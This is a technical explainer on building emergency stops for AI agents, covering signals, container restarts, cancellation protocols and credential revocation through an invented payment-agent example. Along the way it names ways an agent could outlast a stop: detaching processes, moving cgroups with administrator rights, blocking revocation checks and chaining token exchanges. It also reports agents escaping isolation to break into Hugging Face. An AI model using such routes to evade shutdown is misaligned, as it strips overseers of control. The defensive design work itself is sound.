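# Emergency stop design for autonomous AI systems: session stops, kill switches and signed halts

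## What an emergency stop is and what it has to stop

An emergency stop is a control that halts a running system, overrides every other command and stays in force until a person deliberately lifts it. With autonomous AI systems, people use the phrase for three different controls. A session stop ends one run of an agent, which is an AI model running in a loop with a program that carries out the actions it chooses. The agent keeps its identity and permissions, and whoever started it can start it again. A kill switch takes away the system's ability to act, at some scale, until someone restores it. A signed halt is an emergency stop issued as a cryptographically signed order that states who stopped what. It binds every enforcement point (a component that can refuse or cut off an action, such as a network gateway, an operating system or a payment service) until a signed release arrives. The signature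 lets an outsider check later who gave the order.

Session stops and kill switches exist as products. Signed halts have no settled standard, and the proposals for them cover different parts of the design. *AIGCSEP* (2026) is an Internet-Draft, a working document published for discussion that is not a standard. It describes a scoped emergency stop, which lets an authority halt any subset of the AI instances it governs at one of three severity levels. It also describes a cryptographically secured control channel that the instances cannot see. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) covers what happens after an agent has halted, and requires a named person to sign a decision before the agent may resume.

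The press and vendors use "kill switch" for nearly all of this. IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated* uses the term for a mechanism that shuts down an agent before it does more damage. The Indian Express (2026) uses it for bringing whole advanced AI systems to a complete halt. Vendors use it even more loosely. The switch in ZeroCopy Systems' *The Problem Is Architectural* refuses to sign financial transactions, while the agent keeps running and reasoning. Kelly describes Waxell's product as a single stop that works on a session, a workflow or an agent. KILLSWITCH.md (2026) is a text file of cost limits and forbidden actions that the agent loads at startup, so it depends on the agent's compliance unless another program enforces those limits.

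*Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (2025), which presents a benchmark for kill switches, adopts the industrial idea that the ability to halt a process belongs to its surroundings and not to the process itself. It mainly studies content placed in web pages or tool outputs to make a malicious agent stop its task. Attackers use the same channel when they hide instructions in material an agent will read. Where such a switch works, the task ends but the agent keeps its credentials, so it is a session stop in the terms above, although the paper calls it a kill switch.

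### The parts of an agent

In *The Law of Stop*, a legal study of how societies halt dangerous systems, Perez (2026) describes agentic AI as an assemblage of models, tools, credentials, cloud infrastructure and human users. He concludes that stopping it at one point may leave the activity running elsewhere. Whether it does depends on how the parts fit together.

An invented company uses AI agents to pay its suppliers' invoices. It runs 40 payment agents on 10 computers (hosts). Each agent makes 6 tool calls a minute, or 240 a minute in total. A tool call is one action that the model requests and something outside the model executes. Each agent holds an access token, a credential that the payment service accepts for 60 minutes after issue. The payment service queues instructions before paying them, and the queue holds 5 minutes of submitted instructions. All of these figures are made up and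 rounded to keep the arithmetic easy.

To make a payment, the harness, which is the program that runs the model in its loop, first sends the model an invoice and its instructions. The model replies with a tool call to pay the supplier a certain amount. This reply is only text and doesn't move any money. The harness then sends the payment instruction and the token to the payment service, which checks the token, accepts the instruction and queues it. The harness passes the service's answer back to the model, and the loop repeats. On a big job, the agent may start a sub-agent, for example to match invoices against delivery notes. The sub-agent runs its own loop, usually with permissions derived from those of the agent that started it.

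The seven things to stop are the model, the harness, the tools, the credentials, the sub-agents, the queued work and the service that runs the model. The model and the service are easy to confuse. All 40 agents may use the same model, and the service is the servers that compute its replies for them and for all its other users. "Stopping the model" can therefore mean cancelling one reply or cutting off every customer.

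| If someone stops only | this halts | and this can keep going |
|---|---|---|
| one reply from the model | the text under generation | the harness, which may ask again; calls it has already sent |
| one agent's harness | that agent's loop | commands already running on other machines; sub-agents in separate processes; the token; queued payments |
| one tool | actions through that tool | the loop and all the other tools |
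| the agent's credentials | new actions that need them, once services refuse them | the loop; actions that need no credential or a different one; payments already in the queue |
| one sub-agent | that sub-agent's loop | the agent that started it, which can start another |
| the payment queue | payments not yet made | the agents, which go on submitting instructions and using other tools |
| the service that runs the model | new choices by every agent that depends on it | running commands, tokens and queued payments; agents whose harness can switch to another provider |

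Stopping an agent's loop doesn't undo or halt what it has already set in motion, while blocking its effects leaves the loop running and able to try other actions. ZeroCopy Systems argues for blocking effects, because if every trade or transfer needs a signature and the agent never holds the signing key, refusing to sign blocks the action wherever the decision came from. That is a good argument for payments, where all the harm has to pass through the signing step. It is much weaker for an agent that can also run commands, send email and edit files, because those actions need no signature from the payment system.

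The same division existed between organisations in the break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Perez reports that in July 2026 some 1,200 OpenAI agents in an internal test of cyber capabilities, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, found a way to communicate and reached the open internet, and that about 700 of them broke into Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut it down but could not tell who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. Hugging Face could shut the agents out of its own systems, the stop that mattered most to it, but others controlled the harness, the agents' other credentials and the model service. Stopping the agents at any of those points required someone who knew whose agents they were.

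A stop at the model service, by contrast, can shut off far too much. Perez recounts that on June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

### Where the idea comes from

The emergency stop comes from machinery, where standards have governed it for more than thirty years. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) adopted a European standard from 1992 as the first edition of ISO 13850, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (1996). The current third edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), defines the emergency stop as a function, started by a single human action, that averts or reduces hazards to people, machinery or work in progress. ISO has had this edition under periodic review since October 2025.

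The central requirement is that an emergency stop must override all other functions and operations in every operating mode of the machine. It must also be available at all times. Once triggered, it stays in force until someone resets it by hand, and until then no start command may have any effect on the stopped operations. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which applies from January 2027, likewise says that the operating mode an operator selects overrides every other mode but not the emergency stop.

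The override has one limit, which is that the stop must not impair other protective functions. ISO's examples are the release of trapped people and fire suppression.

For the payment agents, "all other functions" would include some that people don't usually think of as commands, such as automatic retries in the harness, the scheduler that launches agents each morning, the supervisor program that restarts any process that dies, and an employee typing "continue". A stop that any of these can override is a session stop, however its button is labelled. The stop would spare protective functions such as logging, fraud checks and the means of recalling a payment.

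ISO also requires a design that lets a person press the button without having to consider what will happen next. People may not press it even when doing so is safe. Perez describes a death at Davis station in Somerville, Massachusetts, in February 2026. A man fell at the bottom of an escalator and his shirt tightened around his throat. Riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without pressing the marked stop button, until a transit employee stopped the escalator. He died ten days later. Those riders needed neither expertise nor permission to press it. The person at the payment company would also have reason to hesitate, since, as IT Brew points out, shutting down an AI model can disrupt critical services that rely on it. Under ISO's approach, the designer works out in advance how the machine comes to rest without creating new hazards, so that the operator only has to press the button.

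Two other machine-safety provisions also apply well to AI agents. The European Union requires that where machines work together, the stop controls can halt both the machine they are on and all related equipment whose continued operation may be dangerous. For an agent, related equipment includes sub-agents and a payment queue. ISO treats the emergency stop as a backup that may not replace other safeguards, and exempts machines on which it would not reduce the risk. An agent that can do irreversible damage in one call, before anyone has noticed, is close to that exempt case, because a limit on what the call can do protects better than an emergency stop.

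### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

How a machine comes to rest is a separate matter from whether the stop is an emergency stop. The stop categories come from IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2021), the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, better known as IEC 60204-1. Control Design's *Standards and options for e-stops*, in which staff of component makers answer a reader's question, explains them as follows:

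- Category 0 removes power from the machine's actuators (its motors, cylinders and other moving mechanisms) at once. The stop is uncontrolled, like pulling the plug and waiting.
- Category 1 keeps the power on while the machine brakes under control, and removes it once motion has ceased.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on. An ordinary pause in production works this way.

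An emergency stop must be category 0 or category 1, chosen by risk assessment. Category 2 does not qualify, because the machine still has power after it stops and can start again without any further step.

A category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, can be more dangerous than a category 1 stop, which keeps power on for braking. A heavy flywheel goes on turning dangerously for a long time after its power is cut, whereas a powered brake would stop it sooner. According to Automation World's *The Latest on Emergency Stops*, the US electrical standard for industrial machinery, NFPA 79, allowed only category 0 emergency stops until its 2002 revision added category 1.

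IEC wrote these categories for electrical machines, so applying them to agents is only an analogy. But they sort the available stops quite well if "permission to act" replaces power. In a category 0 stop, the payment service refuses all 40 tokens at once, leaving any unfinished work incomplete. Unless someone halts the queue too, the service will still make the payments it has already accepted, much as a flywheel keeps turning without power. In a category 1 stop, each payment in progress is completed or reversed before the tokens are revoked. In a category 2 stop, the harness pauses but the tokens stay valid. A session stop works this way, so under IEC's rule it would not count as an emergency stop.

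A Category 1 stop needs more care with agents than with motors, because a controlled stop relies on whatever does the braking. On a machine, the braking equipment is among the safety-related parts of the control system. If the payment agents finish their own work, the stop relies on the same agents that may have malfunctioned. A separate program that completes or reverses open payments would allow an orderly stop without relying on the agents, but it would have to be built beforehand.

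The analogy with machine emergency stops fails in two places. First, a machine has one location, while an AI system may still have a copy running on another host after its power is cut. The second difference comes from Perez, who divides the history of stopping into four stages: the escalator, with one button and a visible hazard; the process plant, where shutdown has to follow a sequence; the railway, where a stop in one place affects traffic elsewhere; and agentic AI, where control is spread over many actors. He finds the last stage new because a sufficiently capable system can act strategically against the interruption and work around it. ISO 13850 has no rule for this because motors don't do it.

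### What to ask of any stop

Since the label on the button says so little, the useful description of a stop is a set of answers to seven questions:

- What does it reach? It might be one run, one host, all 40 agents, or the agents together with their sub-agents and the payment queue.
- How fast is it? The time that counts runs from the decision to stop until the last harmful action, and the agents keep making calls in between.
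- Who may order it? At the payment company that could be any clerk who sees a wrong payment, the security team, the bank or the provider of the model.
- Does it last? A rebooted host or the next morning's schedule may bring an agent back.
- Who can lift it? The person who can restart the agents need not be the person who stopped them, and perhaps should not be.
- Can anyone prove it? An auditor may want evidence that a particular person gave the order, and will also want evidence that every agent obeyed it.
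- Can the system undo it? An agent with administrator rights on its own host may be able to restart its harness or issue itself a new token.

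## Interrupting a process or a session

People usually stop an agent by interrupting it. For example, a user sees it editing the wrong file, presses a key and types a correction. The harness then has to pass the interrupt to the programs it has started on the same computer and, over a network, to the model provider and any remote tools or agents. The operating system can force almost any local process to end, but the harness can only send remote systems a request to stop.

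### Signals and process trees

On Linux, every running program is a process, and the operating system interrupts a process by delivering a signal. According to *signal(7)*, the Linux manual page on the subject, each signal has a disposition, which determines how the process behaves on delivery. A program can often replace the default disposition with code of its own (programmers call this catching the signal) or ignore the signal altogether. Four signals matter most here:

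| Signal | Usual origin | Can the program catch or ignore it? |
|---|---|---|
| SIGINT | Ctrl+C at the keyboard | yes |
| SIGTERM | the `kill` command, unless the user names another signal; container software | yes |
| SIGKILL | an operator or a supervisor program, often after SIGTERM has failed | no |
| SIGSTOP | an operator who wants to freeze the process | no |

According to Debian's copy of the manual, SIGKILL and SIGSTOP "cannot be caught, blocked, or ignored." With SIGKILL, the kernel (the core of the operating system) ends the process without running any more of the program's code. The main exception is a process stuck inside the kernel, for instance waiting on a failed disk, which may not end until the wait is over. SIGSTOP, a category 2 stop in the machine-safety terms above, freezes a process with its memory and open connections intact until another signal, SIGCONT, resumes it.

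A harness that catches SIGINT can close its connection to the model, stop the command it is running and save a record of the session. But a badly written harness can catch the signal and do nothing.

In many coding agents, the key press reaches the harness as a plain character instead of a signal, and the harness acts on it. Full-screen terminal programs usually set the terminal to deliver keys this way, and Esc produces no signal in any mode. If the harness has hung, Esc does nothing, and the user has to send a signal from another window.

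When a harness runs a shell command, it starts a child process, which may start children of its own. If the parent is killed, its children keep running, and the kernel assigns them a new parent, typically process 1, the first process on the system. SIGKILL can therefore leave more processes running than SIGTERM, even though it is the more forceful signal, because only SIGTERM gives the harness a chance to stop its children before it exits.

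Linux has two ways to stop a whole tree of processes. The older one is the process group, a set of processes that a single signal can reach. A shell normally gives each command line its own group, and Ctrl+C sends SIGINT to every process in the foreground group. Agent tools use groups too. protocli's *Stop Background Shell (bg_stop)* describes a tool that sends SIGTERM to a background command's process group, then SIGKILL three seconds later if the group's leader is still alive. This appears to allow a child that ignores SIGTERM to survive if the leader exits within those three seconds.

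A process can also leave its group. The command `setsid`, for example, starts a program in a new session and group, where a signal to the old group no longer reaches it. Control groups, or cgroups, still contain such a program, because the kernel places each new process in its parent's cgroup and detaching from the shell doesn't remove it. On Linux 5.14 or later, an operator can write `1` to the cgroup's `cgroup.kill` file, and the kernel sends SIGKILL to every process in that cgroup and those beneath it, including any that start during the operation. A process needs write access to the cgroup files to move itself to another cgroup, which an ordinary user's process generally lacks but an agent with administrator rights on its host may have.

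### Grace periods and automatic restarts

A container packages a program with its own isolated set of processes, and on Linux it relies on cgroups. To stop a container, Docker, the best-known container software, sends its main process SIGTERM, a request to exit. If the process is still running after a grace period, Docker forces it to stop with SIGKILL. The default grace period is 10 seconds for Linux containers and 30 seconds for Windows ones. If an operator sets it to −1, Docker waits indefinitely for the program to exit.

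The main process normally runs as process 1 inside its container. When it dies, the kernel kills every other process in the container. But the kernel doesn't apply SIGTERM's default action to process 1, so a harness that runs as process 1 and has no SIGTERM handler keeps running until the grace period ends.

Kubernetes, which runs containers across many hosts, manages them in units called Pods, each holding one or more containers. Kubernetes' *Pod Lifecycle*, in its edition for version 1.35, gives this sequence for deleting a Pod:

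1. The cluster marks the Pod as terminating and starts a grace period of 30 seconds by default.
2. Kubernetes' program on the host, the kubelet, runs any shutdown script that the developer has attached. A script that overruns the grace period gets two extra seconds.
3. The container software sends SIGTERM to process 1 in each container.
4. When the grace period expires, it sends SIGKILL to every process still running in the Pod.

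If the kubelet restarts during the wait, the full grace period begins again. An operator can force the deletion with a grace period of zero. Kubernetes then removes the Pod from its records without waiting for the host to confirm that the processes have ended, so the Pod can keep running for a short while after its record is gone.

The 40 payment agents together make 240 tool calls a minute. If their harness ignores SIGTERM, they would make another 40 calls during Docker's 10-second grace period, or 120 during Kubernetes' 30-second one. If the harness catches the signal and stops requesting actions, they would make no further calls.

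Kubernetes is a bigger obstacle because it is designed to keep programs running. Its default restart policy, "Always", restarts a container after any exit, whether the program crashed, finished or received SIGKILL from an operator. The first restart is immediate. Later ones wait 10, 20, then 40 seconds, and so on up to five minutes, and the delay resets once the container has run for ten minutes without problems. Someone who logs in to a host and kills a misbehaving harness may therefore see it restart within seconds.

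Deleting the whole Pod may not help. If a controller manages the Pod, as is usual for a service meant to run continuously, it creates a near-identical replacement. Kubernetes' controllers stop counting a Pod as soon as its shutdown begins, so the replacement can start during the old Pod's grace period, and two copies of a payment agent can run at once for up to half a minute. To remove the agent, the operator has to set the controller's number of copies to zero, and the agent stays off only until a person or a script raises that number.

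### One key press in a coding agent

A developer at the payment company is using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair the program that matches invoices to deliveries. The developer presses Esc while the agent is running a test suite as an ordinary shell command. The agent also has an export of supplier records running as a background job and a background sub-agent reading old invoices. Separately, a scheduled task in Anthropic's cloud reviews the company's code changes every morning.

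According to Anthropic's *Interactive mode*, Esc stops the current response or tool call and keeps the work done so far. The test suite is the current tool call, so it ends. The export is a background command, so it keeps running, and Anthropic sets no time limit on such commands in a local session like this one. The sub-agent stops when the developer presses Ctrl+X followed by Ctrl+K twice within three seconds, which kills all background sub-agents in the session. Anthropic runs the cloud task even when the developer's computer is off.

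| | Esc | Exiting the session | SIGKILL to the harness process alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite (running command) | ends | ends | can keep running without a parent |
| Export | keeps running | ends | can keep running without a parent |
| Sub-agent (in the background) | keeps running | ends | its loop ends; commands it started can keep running |
| Scheduled cloud task | runs next morning | runs next morning | runs next morning |
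| Credentials | stay valid | stay valid | stay valid |

Anthropic documents what Esc interrupts and how background jobs are cleaned up at exit. The SIGKILL column follows from how Linux treats orphaned processes. The sub-agent entries assume that the sub-agent's loop runs inside the harness process.

Small differences in the set-up would change the table. A sub-agent in the foreground is part of the current tool call, so Esc should stop it. When that sub-agent's run ends, Anthropic's software also ends any background command it started. If the developer sends the session to the background instead of exiting, the export keeps running. A foreground command that reaches its time limit usually moves to the background and keeps running.

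A user can type further instructions while Anthropic's Claude Code is working, and the program queues them until it can deliver them. When the user presses Esc, Claude Code sends the queued messages right away. If the user had queued "then update the suppliers' bank details", pressing Esc to stop the agent would start it on that update. ISO 13850 would rule this out because it bars start commands after an emergency stop.

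Esc also does different things on different screens. In the view that lists background sessions, it returns the user to the shell while those sessions keep running. A user attached to a background session that is waiting to repeat a task can press Ctrl+C twice to detach, but the task then continues on schedule. Anthropic advises pressing Esc first to stop the task, but someone in a hurry could easily pick the wrong key.

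Schedules that live inside a session are shorter-lived than cloud tasks, though sometimes only slightly. In *The Two Claude Code Schedulers That Run on Your Machine*, rickhigh writes that a loop set to repeat at fixed intervals runs until the user stops it or seven days pass. According to an unofficial summary at jc-aiwiki, resuming an old session restores its unexpired scheduled tasks but not its background commands. The owners of a company's account have the broadest control over cloud schedules. Anthropic lets them switch off scheduled tasks for all members, which stops existing tasks and prevents new ones. This is closer to a kill switch than to an interrupt, because scheduled tasks stay off and only certain people can use the switch.

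Other tools also commonly have separate controls for different kinds of work. In Devin, another coding agent, Ctrl+C or Esc interrupts the agent, while the user cancels a sub-agent by selecting it in a panel and pressing x. The *Background Jobs Tool* in Docker's agent software has a dedicated call that stops a background job and its child processes. Separate controls let a developer redirect the agent without losing a two-hour build, but they work much less well for someone who wants to stop everything, because that person has to remember what is running and where.

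### Cancellation as a request

Operating-system signals can't reach work that has been sent to another computer. The harness can close the connection or send a message asking the remote system to stop, but whether the work stops depends on how that system responds.

Closing the connection to the model provider stops some responses but not others, depending on how the request began. OpenAI cancels an ordinary response when the harness closes the connection. A response in background mode, which OpenAI offers for tasks that take minutes, keeps running unless the harness cancels it with a separate call. That call works only on background responses, according to OpenAI's *Cancel a response*. Unplugging the harness from the network would therefore leave a background response generating, although the finished text couldn't trigger a tool call with no harness connected.

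A "cancelled" status is poor proof that a job has stopped. Jha (2025), in *Unexpected Behavior in Background Responses API*, reported cancelling a background response within a second of starting it on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. The status first read "cancelled", but a few minutes later it read "completed" and the full response was available. A volunteer moderator replied that cancellation there is "best effort" and that some jobs will run to completion. This is one user's experience from July 2025 and a volunteer's explanation, so it is weak evidence about how the service behaves now.

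Many harnesses connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for sending requests to outside programs, called servers. Under the protocol's *Cancellation* (2026), a server that receives a cancellation notice "SHOULD" stop processing the request. In technical standards, "SHOULD" marks a recommendation that allows exceptions. Servers "MAY ignore cancellation notifications" if they don't recognise the request, if they have already finished it, or if "The request cannot be cancelled", which is left to the server to judge.

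The protocol also makes a refusal hard to notice. A server that complies should send no response, and the client (here, the harness) should ignore any response from a server that carries on, so the two cases look much the same to the harness. In the Model Context Protocol's Ruby library, the waiting program reports a "cancelled" error whether the request or the cancellation reaches the server first. A log entry reading "cancelled" may therefore mean only that the harness stopped waiting.

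The Agent Client Protocol handles cancellation better. A receiver that cancels a request returns a distinct result or error code, and one that doesn't cancel it returns its normal response. The sender still can't force a stop, but it can tell from the response that cancellation failed.

Google's Agent2Agent protocol, or A2A, lets one agent hand a task to another that may belong to a different company. Google's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* describes the agents as "potentially opaque", meaning they can cooperate without access to each other's internal state. Google Cloud's *Package a2a.v1* gives only a limited assurance about cancelling such a task: "If supported one should expect no more task updates for the task". Updates could stop while the work continues, and the agent that asked cannot see inside the other to check. A later reference, Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*,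 describes the call more simply as one that cancels a task in progress. The protocol still allows for refusal, and the errors that General Intelligence Systems lists in its A2A software include one for a task that is "not in a cancelable state".

The defence company Anduril makes software that assigns tasks to agents, a term it uses for more than AI models running in a loop. Anduril's *CancelTask* immediately ends a task that no agent has received yet. Once an agent has received the task, that agent is "responsible for deciding whether cancellation is possible or not", and if it refuses, it must return an error that explains why.

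It is reasonable to let a receiver decline a cancellation request, because the work may already be finished, or stopping halfway may do more harm than finishing, as with a transfer that has left one account but not yet reached the other. Requiring servers to cancel an irreversible action also wouldn't make it reversible. But if the receiver itself has gone wrong, the decision to stop rests with the component that people have least reason to trust.

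### Where an interrupt falls short

For ordinary work, an interrupt is the right tool. It takes one key press, the agent keeps what it has done, and the user can correct the instruction and continue in the same session. Whoever started the agent can stop it without asking anyone. Users hesitate far less than they would over an emergency button, because a mistaken interrupt wastes only a few seconds. If every interrupt required a formal release, people would probably interrupt later and less often, and more small errors would become large ones.

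An interrupt causes little disruption because the session is easy to restart, but for the same reason it can't serve as an emergency stop. Any mechanism that blocks a relaunch has to be outside the session. An interrupt also leaves permissions unchanged. If a payment agent gave a script a copy of its access token, the script could keep running after the harness stops and use the token until it expires.

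Interrupts differ in how much they rely on the cooperation of the thing they are meant to stop. Esc needs a harness that is still responding, SIGTERM needs a program that exits on receiving it, and a protocol cancellation needs a server that honors it. SIGKILL and `cgroup.kill` need nothing from the agent, which makes them the most dependable interrupts available, but each acts on a single host. The payment company would have to use them on all 10 of its hosts, and the default restart policy could still restart the harnesses. If an operator killed all 40 harnesses at 9:00 and Kubernetes restarted them, a harness that kept its token in a file outside the container could resume paying invoices at once, and a token issued at 8:50 would work until 9:50.

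## Revoking credentials and cutting connections

Revoking a credential blocks an agent at the service it calls, so the operator doesn't have to find where the agent is running. Once an operator revokes a payment agent's token, a payment service that checks for revocation refuses any further call that uses it, whether the call comes from a script that kept the token, a restarted harness, or a copy of the agent on a host the company has forgotten it owns.

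How quickly the refusals begin depends mostly on how the service checks credentials, which varies with the kind of credential.

### Kinds of credential and how to withdraw them

An API key is a long random string that a service gives to a customer and looks up in its records at every request. To revoke a key, someone deletes it from those records, and the service rejects it once the change reaches all its servers. API keys often have no expiry date, so a key works for anyone who holds it until someone deletes it.

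Tokens usually expire. Many services issue them under OAuth 2.0, a standard for giving a program limited access to an account. The standard leaves the form of the token open, and *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) distinguishes two main designs. An opaque token is a meaningless string that refers to a record held by the issuer, so the service has to check it with the issuer. A self-contained token carries its permissions and expiry time under the issuer's signature, which the service can verify without contacting the issuer.

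Richer (2015), in *OAuth 2.0 Token Introspection*, defines how a service checks whether a token is valid. The service sends the token to the issuer, which replies with a field called "active", set to true or false. For a revoked token, the reply should contain nothing else, not even a reason, because a reason would disclose the issuer's internal state. The service therefore can't tell an emergency stop from an ordinary expiry. A harness whose request is refused will probably treat the refusal as an expiry and request a new token.

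Cloud providers let a program take on a role, which is a named set of permissions, and give it temporary credentials for one session. On Amazon Web Services, a role session lasts between 15 minutes and 12 hours. An administrator can't cancel the credentials, but can add a rule to the role that blocks every session that began before a given time. A program that still has the right to take on the role can start a new session, so the administrator has to remove that right as well.

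A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular agent. The agent has to sign with the matching private key, so a copied certificate is useless on its own, unlike a copied token. Services can check certificates locally, and some issuers keep lifetimes so short that revocation hardly matters. "Short-lived" covers a wide range, though. The Internet-Draft *Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) recommends 30 days for agents' certificates and allows up to 90, relying on revocation "within seconds" to make up for the long lifetimes. If a service missed the revocation of the 40 payment agents' certificates with 30 days left, the agents could make more than 10 million further calls.

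### What a revocation request does

Lodderstedt and colleagues designed OAuth's standard revocation request for cleanup, such as after a user logs out or uninstalls an app, and not as a general defence against stolen tokens. Only the program that a token was issued to may send the request. At the payment company that program is the harness, so an operator who can't find a harness, or doesn't trust it, needs the issuer's administration tools to revoke its tokens. The standard allows for this by requiring programs to handle cases where the issuer cancels tokens to counter a threat.

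Revoking an agent's refresh token works better than revoking only its access token. An agent often holds both, and it exchanges the refresh token for new access tokens. If the operator revokes only the access token, the agent may be able to get another one at once, because the standard allows the issuer to cancel the refresh token too but doesn't require it. If the operator revokes the refresh token, an issuer that can revoke access tokens should also cancel all those that came from the same grant (the original permission). Some issuers can't, and their access tokens keep working until they expire.

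The issuer's reply to a revocation request is weak evidence that the token was revoked. The issuer returns the same code for a token it has just revoked and for one it doesn't recognise, so a mistyped token gets the same reply as a correct one.

### How long a revoked token keeps working

A revoked token keeps working until it expires if the service checks it locally. If the service checks with the issuer instead, the token works until the service's cached copy of the issuer's last answer expires. Richer allows services to cache these answers to reduce traffic, but never beyond the token's expiry time. In either case, the revocation may also take a moment to spread among the issuer's servers.

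The table assumes that the 40 payment agents keep making 240 calls a minute, that every call goes to the payment service, and that the operator has also revoked the refresh tokens.

| How the payment service checks tokens | Longest time a revoked token works | Further calls, at most | Requests to the issuer per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens, checked locally | 60 minutes | 14,400 | 40 |
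| 5-minute tokens, checked locally | 5 minutes | 1,200 | 480 |
| 60-minute tokens, checked with the issuer, answers cached for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 120 | 4,840 |
| 60-minute tokens, checked with the issuer at every call | almost none | calls already under way | 14,440 |

The call figures are upper limits. If the agents obtained their tokens at evenly spread times, the average token has half its life left when the operator revokes it, and the agents make about 7,200 more calls if the tokens last 60 minutes.

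Replacing hourly tokens with a check at every call multiplies the issuer's load by about 360 (last column), and each check delays a payment.

Shorter tokens also make the company depend more on the issuer. If the issuer goes down for ten minutes, 60-minute tokens expire for only about 7 of the 40 agents, but 5-minute tokens expire for all of them. A 5-minute token is in effect a lease, a permission that lapses unless it is regularly renewed, and it lapses in the same way whether someone stopped the agent deliberately or the issuer failed.

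A service that checks the token on every call with the issuer needs a rule for when it can't reach the issuer. If it fails closed, an outage at the issuer halts the agents and every other program that uses the same issuer. If it accepts unchecked tokens, anyone who can block the route to the issuer can keep a revoked token working. An agent with administrator rights on the right machine might be able to do this.

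Larsson allows a service at a site with unreliable connections to keep accepting an agent's valid certificate for up to five minutes without reaching the issuer, but the service must suspend every action above minimal risk in the meantime. This is a sensible compromise because it limits both how long the gap lasts and what an agent can do during it, but revocation "within seconds" isn't guaranteed at those sites.

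Richer asks designers to weigh how sensitive the protected service is, and suggests that highly sensitive ones could do without caching. The payment company could check every payment with the issuer but use answers a few minutes old for requests to read past invoices, since an agent that reads invoices for five minutes too long probably does little harm.

### Sessions and open connections

Services that check tokens locally don't have to wait for a token to expire if the issuer can notify them that it has been revoked. In 2013 there was no standard way to send such a notice. *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) now defines messages that cooperating organisations can send each other about users, devices and sessions. It refers to "human or robotic users", so the messages can concern agents.

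The most important message here is session-revoked. A service that receives it should treat the specified session as over. Suppose a payment agent signs in through the company's identity provider, the system that verifies its users' identities, and the payment service then opens its own session. If the company disables the agent at the identity provider, that session may continue because the payment service has already checked the agent's identity. A session-revoked message can specify the session by its identifier or by a combination such as a user, a device and a customer account, in which case it covers every matching session. One message could therefore end all of an agent's sessions from one host without anyone listing them.

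Each message can record both when the revocation took place and when the sender issued the message, so the receiver can measure the delay. In the profile's sample messages, whose times are only illustrative, the delay is 168 seconds. The 40 agents would make 672 calls in that time.

The scheme works only if the receiver cuts the access when the sender notifies it. The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum requirements for compatible products and includes session-revoked among its use cases, but it doesn't require support for every use case, so a buyer would have to ask a vendor whether its product supports session-revoked. The profile also has a message for changed or revoked credentials. Its list of credential types includes certificates and passwords but not API keys, though two parties can agree to add other types.

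Some connections stay open after the credential used to open them is revoked. Databases, for instance, commonly check a password only when a program connects, then accept commands over that connection for hours, so an operator who changes the password also has to close the existing connections.

The company can also cut connections from its own side. A firewall that blocks outgoing traffic from the 10 payment hosts stops new calls whatever credentials the agents hold, even to services that offer no revocation. The company can cut the link to the model provider the same way. But a firewall rule only covers hosts the company knows about, so it misses a copy of an agent on an unknown host, which is the case revocation handles best. It also cuts off everything else running on the hosts it covers.

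### One identity per agent

An operator can revoke a single agent's access only if that agent has credentials of its own. If 40 payment agents share an API key with the nightly accounting export, deleting the key to stop one faulty agent also stops the other 39 and the export. An operator who knows this will hesitate, and may investigate first while the faulty agent keeps making payments.

*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), another Internet-Draft, therefore requires a separate identity for each running instance, even when two instances run the same code. It must be possible to revoke that identity without ending the user's session or disabling the user's other agents. Sharif argues that OAuth falls short because it identifies the registered program and not the agent running inside it. He also rejects static API keys, because they don't expire and aren't tied to one instance, and the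 user's own token, because it makes the agent and the user look like the same party.

Lending an agent a human user's session is convenient because the agent can immediately do whatever the user can, but ending that session to stop the agent also locks out the user. A clerk in accounts who lends her session to an agent could lose access while she is trying to repair the damage. If she signs in again and the agent can use the new session, it regains access. Investigators also can't easily tell from the logs which payments were hers.

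This seems to be common. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of respondents couldn't clearly tell agents' activity from people's. According to DIGIT, a technology news site, a report by Gravitee, which sells software for managing APIs and agents, found that only 22% of organisations treated agents as independent identities. Most treated them as extensions of human users or as generic service accounts. Gravitee has a commercial interest in that finding, but the Cloud Security Alliance's survey found a similar problem.

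### Revocation down a delegation chain

A sub-agent may use the token of the agent that started it, in which case revoking that token stops both. If the sub-agent has its own credentials, as Sharif's rule requires, cancelling the parent's permission should also cancel every permission derived from it. Otherwise, when the operator revokes a payment agent's permission, the sub-agents it started keep working.

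An issuer that records which credential was derived from which can invalidate a whole branch when someone revokes the credential at its root. Services that check with the issuer then need only one query per token. The method works well as long as a single issuer handles the whole chain.

Chains that cross organisations need a different method, such as Sharif's design, in which each credential refers to the grants behind it and the service verifies every link back to the person who gave the first permission. Each agent may pass on only part of the permissions it received, and the chain has a default limit of five hops. To stop a whole branch, the service would have to check each link for revocation as well as for a valid signature, which could mean five status checks for one call.

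Even in a carefully designed system, an agent can extend its access by exchanging a revoked token for one that expires later. For example, suppose a payment agent's token is valid from 8:50 to 9:50, and the company revokes it at 9:00. A partner company's issuer checks tokens locally, so it doesn't detect the revocation. At 9:49 the agent exchanges the old token there for a new 60-minute one and gives it to a sub-agent, which can work until 10:49. Each further exchange of this kind could add almost another hour. A rule that no derived credential may expire later than the one it came from would prevent these extensions.

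### Proposals written for agents

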